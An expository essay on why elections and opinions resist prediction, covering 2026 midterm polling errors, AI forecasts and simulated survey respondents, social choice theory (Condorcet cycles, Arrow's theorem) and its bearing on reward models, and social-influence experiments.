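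That model allows for voters changing their minds, because the president's party tends to slip in the polls as a midterm campaign goes on. Forecasters can predict roughly how many voters will drift away without knowing which ones. Party loyalty also limits how far the total can move. Silver Bulletin's *FLIPR midterms model methodology* notes that when partisanship is intense, races don't necessarily shift much between August and November.

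An accurate forecast of a party's vote share can still be a poor forecast of the winner. If a forecast misses by 1.4 points on average and its errors follow a bell curve, a party forecast to get 57% will almost certainly win, but one forecast to get 50.5% will win only about 61% of the time. The forecaster knows just as much about the vote in both cases. To call the second race reliably, she would have to reduce her error to a fraction of a point, and shocks that affect many voters at once are usually larger than that.

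### The 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026, halfway through Donald Trump's second term, Americans elected the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Polls correctly pointed to a strong Democratic result but understated its size. In the national House vote, the polling average put the Democrats almost 9 points ahead and they won by almost 14, an error of 4.7 points according to Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026). Across 27 races for senator or governor, polls understated the Democratic margin by about 4 points on average. The errors ranged from less than a point in Kansas to almost 9 in Texas and Georgia.

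The polls erred in the same direction in 26 of those 27 races. The exception was the governor's race in Pennsylvania. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to favour either party, a split that lopsided would happen about once in 2.4 million elections.

Whether a polling error put the wrong candidate ahead depended on how close the race was. Talking Points Memo's *How Much Did Polls Underestimate Democrats?* (2026) compared final polling averages for 12 Senate races with the nearly complete count. In Georgia the Democrat led the polls by 9 points and won by 18, so the average had the right winner despite a 9-point error. In South Carolina the Republican led by 1 point and lost by 4, so a 5-point error was enough to get the winner wrong.

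The overall forecasts were lucky in the same way. In August, FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026) predicted that Democrats would lead the House vote by 7 points, plus or minus 5, and win between 211 and 253 House seats. Both results fell outside those ranges, with the party winning about 255 to 260 seats. Yet the model favoured the right party in both chambers. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) reports that by election day the model gave Democrats a 98% chance of winning the House and a 79% chance of winning the Senate. If the polling error had been the same size in the other direction, they could well have failed to win the Senate.

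### Who turned out

Pollsters have to predict which of the people they interview will vote. Some rely on what people say they will do. Others, because people tend to exaggerate how likely they are to vote, adjust the answers with a likely-voter model, which may use a person's voting history.

Morris thinks these models caused most of the 2026 error. In his own polls, those who said they would definitely vote had favoured Kamala Harris over Trump in 2024 by 5.2 points. A large survey of actual voters found a margin of about 5 points among the 2026 electorate, so his sample seems to have contained the right mix of people. But in his final poll he assumed that 86% of Harris voters and 81% of Trump voters would turn out. If he had counted only those who said they would definitely vote, the turnout figures would have been 85% and 74%, and his estimate of the electorate would have been about right.

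Models that relied on past voting probably did worse. People who had skipped the 2024 election but said they would definitely vote in 2026 favoured Democrats by about 50 points, and a model that discounts anyone without a recent voting record would have removed many of them. In the last three weeks of the campaign, public polls gave figures for both registered and likely voters 32 times. The likely-voter figure was more Republican in 25 of these cases, where it missed by an average of 4.4 points and the registered-voter figure missed by 2.6.

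That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because almost any adjustment towards Republicans was bound to look bad in a year when Democrats beat their polls. The registered-voter figures were still off by 2.6 points, so turnout doesn't explain everything even in those races. Morris also admits that his check would not show whether Trump voters who had switched parties were avoiding surveys. He is a pollster, and his explanation puts less blame on pollsters' samples than the main alternative does. Pew Research Center said in November that it was "way too early" to identify the causes, because data on who voted take time to compile.

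### Correcting last time's error

The polls had underestimated Trump in 2016, 2020 and 2024, so pollsters worked hard to find the Republicans they were missing. The Czech public broadcaster ČT24 reports in *Americké průzkumy se opět spletly, tentokrát podcenily demokraty* that the New York Times and Siena College gave more weight to respondents who looked likely to lean Republican, judging partly by the car they drove. It adds that such techniques would probably have improved the polls in 2024, but they may have made the 2026 polls worse.

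The pollster Matt Towery gives an example in FOX 13's *Polling after the 2026 midterms* (2026). Republicans were again hard to reach, and pollsters assumed they were reluctant to talk about politics, as in earlier years. Towery now thinks many didn't care and stayed home on election day. If he is right, the same failure to answer polls accompanied votes for Trump in one election and abstention in another.

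Rosenheck's *A post mortem of our election model* describes a model, built by The Economist's data editor, that tries to predict the direction of the polling error, which most forecasters assume is impossible. National polls for Congress usually exaggerate the lead of whichever party is ahead, and on average the final margin has been half as big as the polls implied. The model therefore shrinks the leader's advantage, adjusts it for other signs such as approval ratings, and shifts its forecast for every race accordingly.

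This worked unusually well in 2022 but not in 2026. Rosenheck had also found that in past midterms the president's party did worse when more voters were undecided, and he built that pattern into the model. A change in the national polls that hardly affected other forecasts moved his sharply in the last two weeks of the campaign. His final forecast gave Democrats a 52% chance of winning the Senate, while most others gave them 65–85%. The count after the election put Democrats on track for 260 House seats, one more than the top of his 95% range.

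A forecaster has millions of voters to learn from, but each election gives only one example of the error they share. There were 21 midterms from 1942 to 2022, and polling methods, parties and turnout changed a great deal between them. A rule that fits most of those elections may be a coincidence or may no longer hold. Better models can't do much about this shortage of examples. Interviewing more people about whether they will vote might help, since in 2026 some of the missing information was apparently in the pollsters' own data before they adjusted it.

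### What AI models predicted

Several people published AI forecasts of the midterms, most of which relied heavily on polls. In October the newsletter Rational Ground had Claude and ChatGPT write thousands of scenes a day from an imaginary election-night broadcast, in which an anchor announces the winner of a race. The method came from a 2024 study by Van Pham and Scott Cunningham, who found that ChatGPT predicted events better when asked to tell a story set in the future than when asked for a prediction.

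The experiment covered 123 races. In the "blind" version, each model received only the race, the candidates and the date. In the "briefed" version, it also received the latest polls and fundraising figures. If the Democrat won in six of eight scenes, the newsletter recorded a 75% chance.

In their first two days, the blind models mostly predicted that Republicans would win the Senate races in Texas, Ohio and Kansas, as they usually do. Democrats won all three, by 12, 5 and 5 points in Talking Points Memo's count. With the briefing, the models switched to whoever led the polls. All 24 briefed scenes about Texas that named a clear winner chose the Democrat, although the newsletter's own statistical model gave him a 65% chance. He won, but one result can't show whether such confidence was justified. The newsletter promised to score all the versions after the election, but the October calls already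 suggest that the briefed models mainly repeated the polls.

A smaller test had a similar result. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) asked ten chatbots which party would control Congress. When they could consult polls and betting markets, all ten correctly predicted that Democrats would win both chambers. Without the polls, six predicted a Republican Senate. In late October, Attkisson (2026) published *AI*, which included a forecast that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, made from polls and past results. Grok correctly predicted a Democratic Senate, but it predicted Republican wins in Iowa and Kansas and put the Democratic candidate in Texas ahead by only 2 points.

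Rasmussen (2026), in *Not to Brag But I Predicted 95% of Last Night's Results Accurately*, predicted the election using machine learning and no polls. By her own count the day after the election, she correctly called 97% of House races, 87% of Senate races and 82% of races for governor. Most House seats are safe for one party, so a high score there is less impressive than it sounds. Almost every race she got wrong was a surprise Democratic win, so leaving out polls did not protect her predictions from a national shift.

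FOX 13's AI-assisted model of the Florida governor's race, which combined polls with the station's own turnout calculations, projected a Republican win by 1.1 points. The actual margin was 1.3 points, while the final polls had averaged 4 to 5. The station itself says that one close result doesn't establish a track record. With dozens of people forecasting hundreds of races, somebody was likely to come that close by luck.

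### Pew's test of simulated respondents

Election forecasts allow few comparisons because each race has only one result. A survey has many questions, so it offers a better test of whether simulated people can replace real ones. Pew Research Center ran such a test in 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published that September, compares AI answers with those of Pew's panel, a randomly selected group of US adults it surveys regularly.

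The design gave the AI a good deal of help. Pew Research Center took three surveys, from January, March and April 2026, and built a digital twin of each participant it included (6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 people). Each twin was a prompt to Claude Opus 4.6, which contained:

- demographic facts, from income and county to church attendance;
- whether and how the person had voted in 2022 and 2024;
- 71 answers from a political survey the person had taken in 2025;
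- notes on the person that another model, GPT-5.1, had written in the role of a social scientist.

The twins answered one question at a time, in the same order as the people they copied, and could refer to their earlier answers. For the March and April surveys, Pew started the simulation as soon as the real survey finished. It then weighted both sets of answers to represent the population.

Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points. The difference was over 15 points on about 28% of the questions. These are some of the larger errors:

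| Statement | US adults | Simulated adults |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's performance, January | 37% | 46% |
| Approve of Trump's performance, April | 34% | 46% |
| Immigration officers may cover their faces | 38% | 17% |
| China gains more than the US from their trade | 42% | 98% |
| Have heard a lot about data centres | 25% | 3% |
| Correctly identify a First Amendment right | 52% | 98% |

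The twins estimated presidential approval closely for Democrats but put it at 88% among Republicans in both months, when it was really 72% and then 69%. They missed the decline in Trump's support since early 2025, when his overall approval was last as high as 46%. Pew Research Center found that a history of polls on a question did not generally help. The average error was also 12 points on more than 120 questions Pew had asked in earlier years.

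The simulated answers varied far less than people's. Pew Research Center found that on 47% of the questions, there was at least one possible answer that no twin chose, which never happened in the real surveys. For example, no twin said they slept four hours or less a night, compared with 5% of real adults. The twins also made groups look more uniform than they are. Among simulated Hispanic adults, 97% were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 42% of real Hispanic adults.

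A sample of several thousand real people usually has a sampling error of only one or two percentage points. Thousands of twins don't gain the same accuracy, because one model writes all their answers and many of those answers share its mistakes. In the formula, ρ is large, and adding twins reduces only the part of the error that was already small.

Pew's results may understate what AI can do. Pew ran Opus 4.6 at a low reasoning setting, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Pew also notes that asking a model directly for the overall percentages is generally more accurate than simulating individuals, but it used twins to see where the errors came from. Changing the model doesn't necessarily remove those errors. On a subset of questions, GPT-5.1 made the public look more extreme than it was, while Opus 4.6 made it look more moderate.

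### Which failures are fixable

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, November 2026) reports much smaller errors. Imam trained an open model on more than 12 million published sets of survey results from about 40 countries, for groups such as young women or people without degrees. He measured error as the share of predicted answers that would have to move to another option to match the real result. On 278 questions kept out of the training data, the model's error was 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a simpler statistical model.

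Imam's task was much easier than Pew's, because his model was given the national result for each question and only had to predict how a group differed from it. If 60% of a country supports a policy, the model might have to predict whether the figure for pensioners is 55% or 65%. Assuming that every group matched the national result gave an error of 5.6%, so most of the accuracy came from the real survey. In a separate simulation of a metro closure, the model was given a conventional estimate to start from and predicted that 12% of riders would change their behaviour. Without that estimate, it predicted 45%.

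Imam's training also helped mainly with surveys like those in the training data. On 400 results from such surveys, the model was about as accurate as Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. On new questions its error was 4.7%, compared with 3.7% for Opus 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. He founded the company that sells the model and does not disclose the data or the details of the training, so other researchers can't fully reproduce the results.

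The two studies suggest that some of the errors Pew found are fixable. Training on real results could teach a model how many people sleep badly, choose extreme answers or don't know what the First Amendment protects. Earlier tests of digital twins showed that fine-tuning can make answers more varied but assign them to the wrong individuals, though a campaign that wants only the total could accept that. Giving the model the latest poll easily corrects out-of-date approval ratings, but someone still has to conduct that poll, and the model will repeat the poll's errors, as the briefed chatbots did in Texas.

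Reactions to new events are harder to predict. Fintan Smith, a pollster interviewed in *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026), imagines party leaders running around Westminster in chicken costumes and hitting people. A language model would have no similar event to draw on. It might still guess well, since the newest models did best on Imam's new questions, but those models had the national result to work from. Only people's answers after such an event can show whether the guess was right. Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton tells Key that researchers already have good methods for combining simulated and real respondents, which can make a small survey more precise. That seems a more promising use of simulated respondents than replacing the survey.

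### A simulation of the whole globe

Some companies have promised far more. Aaru, a New York start-up, builds simulated voters from census data, gives each one hundreds of traits and feeds them news. Albergotti (2024), in *No people, no problem*, reported that Aaru had predicted the result of a New York primary to within 371 votes. In September 2024 the company said on its website that "within two years, we will simulate the entire globe", from Ukrainian crops to Baltimore's mayoral election. Its model then predicted that Harris would win the national popular vote by 4.2 points.

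Trump won that vote by about 1.5 points. Aaru's final forecast had Harris narrowly winning the presidency, and Mendoza (2024), in *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election*, reported that most of Aaru's predictions were wrong. Co-founder Cameron Fink replied that the race had been a coin flip and the result was within the margin of error. That is a fair defence of one forecast in a close race, and many forecasts based on real polls also favoured Harris. But it doesn't fit well with a promise to simulate the world, because if Aaru can only call a close election a coin flip, it faces the same limit as other forecasters.

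The two years ended in September 2026. By then Aaru was worth a billion dollars, but its published election record does not show that it can simulate anything close to the whole globe. In March, the news site Axios had published one of Aaru's figures on trust in doctors, at first without saying that the respondents were simulated. In the midterms that November, forecasters still built their models on interviews with real people. Fink had also predicted that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election, and he could still be right if he meant the presidential election of 2028.

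## When a vote has no stable winner

Suppose the campaign had the perfect simulation Aaru promised and knew exactly how every voter ranked every option. It still might not be able to say which option the voters want as a group, because sometimes no such option exists.

### Three blocs and a cycle

A city has money for new buses (A), a clinic (B) or a tax cut (C). Its voters form three blocs of equal size:

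| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buses | Clinic | Tax cut |
| 2 | Clinic | Tax cut | Buses |
| 3 | Tax cut | Buses | Clinic |

The buses beat the clinic with the votes of blocs 1 and 3, the clinic beats the tax cut with blocs 1 and 2, and the tax cut beats the buses with blocs 2 and 3. Each wins with two-thirds of the vote. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though every voter's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such majority cycles in 1785.

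Now suppose the council holds one vote between two of the projects, and a second between the winner and the project left over. The chair decides the order:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses or clinic | Buses | Buses or tax cut | Tax cut |
| Clinic or tax cut | Clinic | Clinic or buses | Buses |
| Tax cut or buses | Tax cut | Tax cut or clinic | Clinic |

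Whichever project the chair saves for the second vote wins.

Voters who foresee this can change how they vote. In the first row, bloc 1 ends up with the tax cut, its last choice. If its members vote for the clinic in the first round, the clinic then beats the tax cut and they get their second choice. When all three blocs think ahead, the first row ends with the clinic, the second with the tax cut and the third with the buses. The chair can still obtain any result, but needs a different order than before.

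A campaign that knows the rankings, the order of the votes and whether voters think ahead can predict the result with certainty, and one that can choose the order can choose the result. But it could not learn what the city wants by collecting more data, because whichever project it named, two-thirds of the voters would prefer one particular alternative.

The voting rule can matter as much as the agenda. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters, whose preferences also form a cycle:

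| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three well-known rules elect three different winners from these ballots:

- The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
- Instant run-off drops the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
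- Ranked pairs looks at every head-to-head contest and ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, which is A's over B. That leaves B on top.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid such trouble. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he considered rules that turn individual rankings into a single ranking for the group, and set four conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
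- The group's ranking covers all the options and is consistent, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everybody prefers A to B, the group's ranking puts A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two against each other, and not on what they think of C.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, only dictatorships meet all four conditions. Under a dictatorship, one person's preference between any two options becomes the group's, whatever the others think.

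Majority voting on each pair of options fails the second condition, as the city's voters show. The Borda count always gives a consistent ranking but fails the fourth condition. For the 23 voters, it ranks C one point above B, but if A withdrew, B would beat C by 13 votes to 10.

The theorem rules out a rule that always meets the conditions, but it does not establish how often a sensible rule will fail or imply that all rules are equally bad. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that, in general, a rule must relax the fourth condition to avoid giving one person or a small group control or a veto.

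Arrow's rules also use only rankings, which don't show how strongly people feel. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* suggests that AI systems may not face this restriction, because they might be able to compare one person's preferences with another's. Before making that comparison, somebody would have to establish that our voter's 8 out of 10 means as much as her neighbour's.

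### Reasons to misreport

Bloc 1's tactical vote for the clinic is an example of a general problem. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) separately studied rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. They proved that if at least three options can win, every such rule either makes one person a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting her ranking.

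To predict tactical votes, a campaign has to know both what voters want and how they expect others to vote. A system that infers preferences from ballots can mistake a voter's tactical second choice for their favourite.

Conitzer and colleagues describe how this could happen when people rate a chatbot's answers from 0 to 10. Suppose one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 and expects two others to give it 6. If she rates it honestly, the average is 5. If she gives it 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to her own view. But if the developers use the median, the result is 6 either way, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply to the median here because it assumes that voters may rank the outcomes in any order, whereas each rater here wants the result to be close to her own rating.

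Officials could also draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice, which would give voters no reason to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, known as random dictatorship, as its main example of combining conflicting preferences without rewarding misreporting. In the city, each project would have a one-third chance of winning. Knowing more about the voters could not improve that forecast, because the uncertainty would come from the random draw.

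### Budgets with two dimensions

Suppose three councillors have to set only a transport budget, and each prefers amounts closer to her own ideal. If their ideals are 10, 15 and 20 million, 15 million beats every other amount, because two of the three would oppose any cut from it and two would oppose any increase.

This stability usually disappears when the councillors also set a hospital budget in the same vote. In the table, each column heading gives a councillor's ideal budgets, with transport first. The numbers below it show how far each proposal is from that ideal, so lower is better.

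| Proposal (transport, hospitals) | Councillor 1 (10, 10) | Councillor 2 (20, 10) | Councillor 3 (15, 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 15, 13 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| First change: 15, 8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 11.0 |
| Second change: 6, 13 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 10.8 |
| Third change: 24, 23 | 19.1 | 13.6 | 9.8 |

Each change passes by two votes to one. Councillors 1 and 2 support the first, 1 and 3 the second, and 2 and 3 the third. Yet all three are much worse off at the end than at the start.

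Richard McKelvey proved in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1976) that this example is typical. With two or more dimensions, usually no proposal beats all the others. When none does, and voters judge proposals by their distance from an ideal, a chair who knows each voter's ideal can move the group from any proposal to any other through a series of majority votes.

To do this, the chair must be free to propose anything and to stop the voting when it suits her, since in the example everyone would gladly return to the first budget. The councillors must also vote honestly at each step without looking ahead. If these conditions hold, software that knew the councillors' ideals could search for a route much faster than a human chair.

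### Why real votes are usually more stable

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker concluded from results like these that elections cannot reveal a will of the people. He pointed to apparent cycles in American history, including in the politics of slavery before the Civil War. Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that the evidence for these cycles was poor.

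Election data support Mackie. In *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, Van Deemen (2014) collected earlier studies of 265 elections and found cycles in 25 of them, about 9%. That figure is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that contains a cycle. In *An Examination of Ranked-Choice Voting in the United States, 2004–2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune examined 182 American elections and found hardly any cycles. One occurred in a close three-way race for a Minneapolis council seat in 2021.

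These figures cover only the candidates who stood. Parties and election rules remove most possible options before anyone votes. A legislature that can amend a budget in thousands of ways has many more opportunities for a cycle.

One reason for the stability is that voters often see the options in roughly the same order, for example from left to right. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority cycles cannot occur when preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option, as 15 million did for the transport budget.

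The city's voters cannot fit on such a line. One of the three projects would have to be in the middle, and voters with single-peaked preferences never rank the middle option last. But each project is the last choice of some bloc.

Preferences don't have to be perfectly single-peaked to make cycles unlikely, and discussion may bring them closer to single-peaked. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. They used data from Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of the public answers questions, reads briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups and answers again. For each poll, they measured the largest share of people whose rankings fitted a single line.

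That share tended to rise after discussion, especially on issues the public had thought about less and among participants who seemed to have learned more. People did not generally come to agree on the best option, so the discussion seems to have clarified what they disagreed about. Discussion may have less effect on familiar issues, which include most of those that decide national elections.

Institutions can also create stability. In *Structure-Induced Equilibrium and Legislative Choice* (1981), Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast pointed out that legislatures rarely allow anyone to propose anything at any time. They divide subjects among committees and restrict amendments. If the three councillors had to vote on transport and hospitals separately, they would settle on the middle of their three preferred amounts for each, 15 million for transport and 10 million for hospitals. Councillors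 1 and 3 would both prefer 14 million for transport and 11 million for hospitals, but they could not propose the two changes together, and neither change could pass alone.

A campaign that knows such rules can predict the result, even though a majority would prefer something else. Riker replied that institutions only move the instability to the choice of rules, because people who keep losing under one set of rules have a reason to change them. Rules are open to dispute, as he said, but they usually change much more slowly than budgets do, so they are often stable enough for a forecast of next month's vote.

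### Training a chatbot on conflicting judgements

Developers who train a chatbot on many people's judgements are also running a kind of election. A reward model's scores cannot form a cycle the way majority preferences can. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, leaving ties aside, scores can match all the majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle.

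Suppose the city's blocs were raters, and A, B and C were answers to a prompt. A predictor that stored the result of each pairing would correctly predict a random rater's choice 67% of the time. Scores that rank A above B and B above C must also rank A above C, and that last prediction is wrong two times in three. Their average accuracy across the three pairings is 56%, and no other set of scores does better. The extra error comes from representing preferences as scores, so more raters would not reduce it.

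Other kinds of model can avoid this problem. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), models that directly predict each comparison learned artificial cycles almost perfectly, although one with too few dimensions could not represent them.

It is less clear how often real raters produce cycles. Liu and colleagues show that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, but they assume that raters draw their rankings independently at random and that no answer is overwhelmingly more popular than the others. Real raters share many standards, such as a dislike of factual errors, which should make cycles less common. In their simulation with three answers, about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings produced a cycle.

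Evidence from real judgements is indirect. A reward model scores each answer from a numerical summary of it. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that more detailed summaries can make the model worse, because a model that distinguishes more answers also has more conflicting comparisons to fit. They tested this on judgements of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As the summaries became more detailed, the error from conflicting comparisons grew, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. But some of the error from conflicting comparisons can arise without a true cycle, when the sizes of the majorities don't fit a single scale.

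Developers may also remove cycles before anyone can study them. The training process in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats cycles as inconsistent labels, and corrects them or gives them less weight when they contradict a trusted reward model. That makes sense if the raters were careless, but every voter in the city was careful and consistent, so the same process would delete a real disagreement.

### Who sets the agenda for a chatbot

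When preferences form an evenly balanced cycle, a standard reward model has no basis for scoring one answer above another. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) notes that randomness in training would probably still give one of them a slightly higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the next stage of training can turn that small lead into a large difference in how often the chatbot gives each answer. Randomness in training can then determine which answer the chatbot favours, just as the chair's choice of agenda can determine the result of a vote.

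The choice of which answers to compare matters too. Standard reward models rank answers much as the Borda count does, and near-copies can change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose 60 raters prefer answer A to answer B and 40 prefer B. If the developers add a copy of B with one clumsy sentence, which everyone ranks just below B, the scores are:

- A gets 2 points from each of 60 raters, or 120.
- B gets 1 point from each of the 60 and 2 from each of the other 40, or 140.
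- The copy gets 1 point from each of the 40, or 40.

B now wins, although most raters still prefer A. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but developers still have to decide what counts as similar.

Halpern and colleagues report that a reward model that has to score answers from a limited set of features can reverse even a unanimous preference between two answers, because doing so lets it fit the other comparisons better. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a way to build scores that respect both unanimous and majority preferences where such scores exist. When the majority preferences form a cycle, the paper's majority condition no longer requires anything, so any scores meet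 it.

Developers can also change the voting rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training objectives that correspond to different classical rules. Halpern and colleagues point out that some developers already change the rule, perhaps without intending to, when they replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win, regardless of the size of each majority.

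Instead of looking for a single best answer, a system can use a maximal lottery, which gives each answer with a set probability. The probabilities are chosen so that no other set would beat them on average in a majority vote. In the city's cycle, each answer is given one time in three. If one answer beats all the others, the lottery always gives that one. Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot towards this result by having versions of it compete to produce the answer people would prefer. This avoids an arbitrary winner, but whichever answer the chatbot gives in the city's cycle, two-thirds of the raters would still prefer another.

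Eckersley would instead let the system treat some comparisons as undecided. Leaving only one comparison in a three-way cycle undecided isn't enough, because accepting A over B and B over C implies A over C. At least two of the three must stay undecided. The system could then ask a person to decide, but asking the whole city would produce the same cycle again.

A chatbot often doesn't need a collective answer, because it can give different users different ones. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who split up and go to different restaurants. They add that splitting up won't always work, for instance if a national government wants one system for all its citizens. The city has the same problem because it has to choose one project for everyone.

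## Arguments and social influence

In the city's cycle, every voter kept the same ranking throughout. Real voters may change their rankings when they see what other people support or hear a new argument. A campaign's perfect record of everyone's views in March could therefore be wrong by November because of these influences alone.

When people can see each other's choices, a small early lead can become a large one. If the first few residents to comment on the city's plans happen to favour the clinic, others may take it more seriously, and their support makes it look even more popular. If different residents had commented first, the buses might have gained the same advantage. The effects of copying, like those of a shared shock, don't cancel out in the total.

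### An artificial music market

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a music market several times in parallel to see how much the results would vary, which nobody can do with an election. They let 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

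The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in an independent group, whose members saw no download counts. In all eight worlds, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider than in the independent group. A song's share also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, although the worlds had the same songs and similar people.

In a second experiment, participants who saw the counts also saw the songs listed in order of popularity, instead of in a randomly arranged grid. This stronger signal made success more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

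Salganik and colleagues' results show that knowing the songs and the general population isn't enough to predict the outcome. Their conclusion that social influence limits prediction "irrespective of how much skill or information one has" goes a little too far, because somebody who also knew each participant's tastes and the order in which they would arrive might have predicted much more. No campaign knows that much about who will speak first and who will be listening.

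### Why identical populations diverge

A simple model called Pólya's urn shows how this happens. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. Each draw represents a new voter who copies a randomly chosen earlier one, with red for the clinic and blue for the buses. The possible results after two draws are:

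- two reds, with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3;
- one of each, with probability (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/3;
- two blues, with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

After n draws, every number of reds from 0 to n is equally likely, with probability 1 ÷ (n + 1). After 1,000 draws, red is as likely to make up 10% of the draws as 50%. If 1,000 voters each chose by tossing a coin instead, red's share would be between about 47% and 53% in 19 cases out of 20.

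The share of red in each urn still settles over time. If eight of the first ten draws are red, red has about a 97% chance of holding a majority in the long run. A forecaster who could only guess at the start can therefore be fairly confident after ten draws.

The balls that start in the urn represent the opinions people hold before they begin copying. With 50 of each colour, red's final share will usually be between 40% and 60%. With three reds and one blue, red's final share averages 75%, but blue ends up with the majority in one urn out of eight.

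This model exaggerates social influence, because every voter copies somebody. Suppose instead that voters copy 80% of the time and otherwise follow their own tastes, which are evenly split. If red has 80% support after ten voters, its expected support falls to about 62% after a thousand and 53% after a million. Support would eventually approach 50% in all such populations, but an election might take place before it got close.

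Something like this may have been happening in the music market. Arnout van de Rijt re-analysed the data in 2019 and found that the worlds with download counts were moving towards the result reached without them. With more participants, the differences between worlds might have shrunk.

### Which party takes which side

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) ran a political version with 4,581 Democrats and Republicans in two experiments. They chose 20 statements on unfamiliar issues on which people had few settled views, such as banning cryptocurrencies. In eight of the ten worlds in each experiment, participants could see which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree with each statement.

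In the first experiment, the average gap between the parties was 8 to 10 percentage points without this information and 21 to 29 points with it, depending on how strongly people identified with their party. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. The gap among the first ten participants predicted the gap among everyone who followed, with a correlation of 0.67. The gap in the worlds without influence was a much weaker guide. (The paper gives that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.)

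The second experiment asked people to explain and predict the parties' positions before giving their own opinion. This seems to have made them think more about the statement and less about what others had said. The gap without influence became a better predictor of the outcome than the first ten participants, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.42 respectively. Chance therefore affected the outcome more when people paid more attention to each other.

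Unlike the music worlds, these worlds showed no sign of converging, partly because participants saw which party was more favourable but not by how much, so one dissenting answer rarely changed what the next person saw. Macy and colleagues think this design is realistic, since people often know which party backs a policy without knowing how popular it is. They don't claim that views on reproductive rights, for example, are equally arbitrary. But a campaign may learn little from its records about which side its own supporters will take on an issue that is new to them.

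### How far a post will spread

Martin and colleagues tried to predict how many times each of 852 million tweets with links, all from February 2015, would be shared, using only facts available before the tweet began to spread. Their best model explained 48% of the variance on a subset of tweets with the fullest records. The content of the tweet explained less than 5%. The average number of shares the poster's past tweets had received predicted the outcome almost as well as all the facts combined, which suggests that collecting more facts of the same kind would not help much.

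To estimate how much better forecasts could get, the researchers simulated posts spreading through a network of 7 million users. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of starting user and infectiousness, which is the average number of new people each sharer passes the post to. When all posts were equally infectious, a forecaster who knew everything except the chance events could explain 93% of the variance. When infectiousness typically varied by 15%, the limit fell to 60%, even though the forecaster knew each post's exact infectiousness. This is probably because more infectious posts also have more variable outcomes. Small errors in estimating infectiousness lowered the limit further. These figures depend on the simulated network, so they don't give the exact limit for real posts.

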